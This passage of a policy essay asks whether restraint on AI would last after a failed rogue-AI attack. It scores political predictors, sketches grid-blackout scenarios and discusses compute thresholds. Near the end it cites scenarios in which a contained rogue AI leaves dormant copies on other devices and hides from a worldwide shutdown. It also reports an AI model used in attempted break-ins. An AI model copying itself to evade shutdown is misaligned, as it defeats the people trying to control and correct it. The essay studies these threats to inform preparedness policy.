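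The Iraq War is a better guide to how governments choose a policy than to how long they keep it. The invasion restrained no American industry, but a ban on superintelligence would, so it would face rich domestic opponents from the start. The war also damaged politicians who had supported it, such as Hillary Clinton, and a badly run AI ban could likewise discredit its supporters.

### How AI scores on seven predictors

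The table shows whether each predictor favours lasting restraint on AI. It separates limits on use, such as a ban on larger models, from conditions on use, such as compulsory audits. The scores are judgements based on the earlier disasters and the evidence below.

| Predictor | Limits on use | Conditions on use |
|---|---|---|
| Economic and military value | Strongly against | Little effect |
| Substitutes | Against a general ban, but slightly in favour of a cap on new models | Little effect |
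| Attribution | Depends on the attack | Depends on the attack |
| Shared harm | Against so far | Against so far |
| Organised defenders | Against | Slightly in favour |
| International bodies | Against | Mixed |
| Rivalry | Strongly against | Against |

Both companies and the American armed forces have a stake in AI. At the White House in January 2025, companies announced Stargate, a data-centre project planned to cost up to $500 billion over four years. An estimated 80,000 American military personnel use Maven, a system that helps find targets in large amounts of sensor data. The Pentagon helped defeat a bill on aircraft location equipment in 2026, and it would have much more to lose from a ban on advanced AI.

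**Substitutes.** Many users have no good replacement for AI as a whole. But if a cap stopped companies from training larger models, they could keep selling their existing ones, so customers would lose only the improvements that larger models would have brought. That loss would grow every year, especially if foreign companies kept improving their models.

OpenAI admitted its part in the July break-in within days. An attack would be harder to trace if the AI system ran on stolen or rented computers in several countries, or if people had directed part of it. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), Anthropic found in September 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in attempted break-ins with little human intervention. Politicians could blame such an attack on AI or on China.

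*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), a report from the American research organisation RAND, describes four exercises in which participants played senior US officials during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Participants favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. Four exercises cannot predict what a president would do, but they suggest that whom officials first blamed would strongly affect the response.

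**Shared harm.** Chatham House expects the best international response when a crisis hurts all the major powers about equally, as the 2008 financial crisis did. The AI incidents of 2026 mostly hurt a few organisations. Even widespread harm may not be enough. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Britain reorganised its response to cyber emergencies, but little international regulation followed because, according to Chatham House, no institution had jurisdiction.

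AI rules have no defenders comparable to the pilots' union and the families who defend the 1,500-hour rule. Auditors would gain from compulsory audits, and state legislators would defend their own laws. Large AI companies might accept some conditions, since an accident at one could bring restrictions on all. But almost nobody would profit from a ban on larger models.

No international body is responsible for coordinating the response to AI incidents, as *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance* points out. National governments have made more progress. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that China's emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. The European Union's voluntary code asks AI companies to report serious disruption of critical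 infrastructure within two days. California requires a report within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

Officials would learn of an attack through these rules, but they would need staff and practice to stop it. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) concluded that response capacity "exists on paper only".

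**Rivalry.** On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on AI that relied on voluntary measures. Small Wars Journal attributes the voluntary approach to his fear that stricter regulation would slow the United States in its race with China. A president who thought China was ignoring a limit adopted after a failed attack would have the same reason to abandon it.

### A week without power, with a known cause

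Suppose a rogue AI system disrupts the power grids of several countries for a week before engineers contain it. Nothing like this has happened, so what follows is inference. The harm would be hard to ignore. In February 2021, a winter storm cut off power to more than four million Texas homes and businesses, many of them for days, and the state attributed 246 deaths to the storm.

If investigators quickly proved that an AI system was responsible, governments would spend the first month using their existing powers. The US Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026 without a new law, and it would have much more reason to act after an attack. Companies would probably pause training on similar systems, as OpenAI did after the break-in at Hugging Face. Some governments might announce a moratorium on larger models.

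Two years after a failed AI attack, the United States and the European Union would probably have binding rules on incident reports, outside audits and the ability to shut systems down. American legislators could work from existing bills, which already contained most of these ideas by late 2026. Governments might also have signed a treaty requiring them to warn one another about dangerous AI systems, which would require little of them until another emergency. Companies and armed forces would be pressing for an end to any moratorium, and legislators would probably have replaced it with a licensing system.

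After ten years, the reporting and licensing rules would probably still be law, though with more exemptions and fewer inspections than at first. Backup equipment and manual controls at power companies might last better, because the owners would already have paid for them. Any new power to monitor data centres or cut off networks could grow, as surveillance powers did after 2001.

A moratorium on AI would probably not last the full ten years. The nine national limits on nuclear power that have ended lasted a median of 11 years, and most of the governments that imposed them had less to lose than the United States or China would.

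### The same attack, with a disputed cause

If the evidence were unclear, governments would spend the first month arguing about who was responsible. The developer might claim that somebody had stolen its model, while power companies might suspect an ordinary software fault. American officials who blamed China would probably consider sanctions or a cyberattack in return, and would be unlikely to ask American AI companies to slow down.

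Two years after the attack, most of the new money would probably have gone to surveillance and cyber defence, including AI systems to protect networks. New limits on AI development would be unlikely. Audit and reporting rules might pass in places that already favoured them, such as the European Union and some American states. Beliefs about the cause could divide along party lines, as trust in health officials did during COVID-19.

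After ten years, the surveillance and defence programmes would probably still be running, with agencies and contractors to defend them. By then, investigators might have established that an AI system caused the blackout, but their findings would compete with newer crises for attention.

A fast and credible investigation could affect the outcome as much as the size of the disaster does. Chatham House recommends that governments prepare to share evidence and attribute attacks jointly, and that they draft agreements before they need them. It cites the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which added hydrofluorocarbons, refrigerants that warm the climate, to the Montreal Protocol. American officials had a full draft ready years before other governments were willing to adopt it.

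Chatham House also wants emergency powers to have fixed triggers and judicial oversight. Planning ahead should speed up a response, but it cannot make rival governments trust each other's evidence.

### Computing thresholds date quickly

Several proposed AI rules apply only to systems trained with more than a certain number of computing operations. The FRONTIER Act sets this threshold at 10²⁶. Suppose better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds every year. A model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need about 10²⁵ after two years and about 10²⁴ after four. Developers could soon train a model as dangerous as one the rule originally covered, but with too few operations for the rule to apply.

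In this example, the computing needed halves about every eight months, so an AI rule could weaken as much in one year as a fine fixed in dollars does in several decades of 3% inflation.

Legislators can reduce this problem by letting an agency change the threshold, or by basing duties on what a model can do. Zhang and colleagues describe how the European code asks companies to sort their models into risk tiers by measured ability. Tests of ability also become outdated, but an agency can usually replace one faster than Congress can amend a statute. The agency could also weaken the rule, as the Federal Reserve did with its rules for mid-sized banks in 2019.

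### A second attack might come too soon

Institutions created after earlier disasters had time to mature. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations was about eight years old when it passed its first major test, at Peach Bottom. Governments might have less time after a failed AI attack because an AI, unlike a damaged reactor, could learn from its failure or copy itself to another site.

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, warns that a contained AI system could leave dormant copies on other devices. If governments restored networks before removing every copy, they would recreate the original danger. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* describes a scenario exercise in Washington in which the players shut down AI worldwide but took a few months to do it. By then, a highly intelligent system was hiding on a few computers. The result depended on assumptions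 about the system's abilities, so it doesn't show how likely a real one would be to survive.

If a second attempt could come within months, governments would need measures that work immediately more than rules that last for decades. Gruetzemacher recommends automatic shut-off mechanisms and stronger infrastructure, which he considers politically easier than slowing AI development. The double-hull rule for oil tankers supports him, since it made oil transport safer without stopping it. Supporters of a halt worry that better-protected governments might feel less need to limit AI itself.

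A second failed attack would renew public attention. Legislators would get several chances to act instead of one, as in a long epidemic, and restraint on AI could then last longer than most of the precedents suggest.
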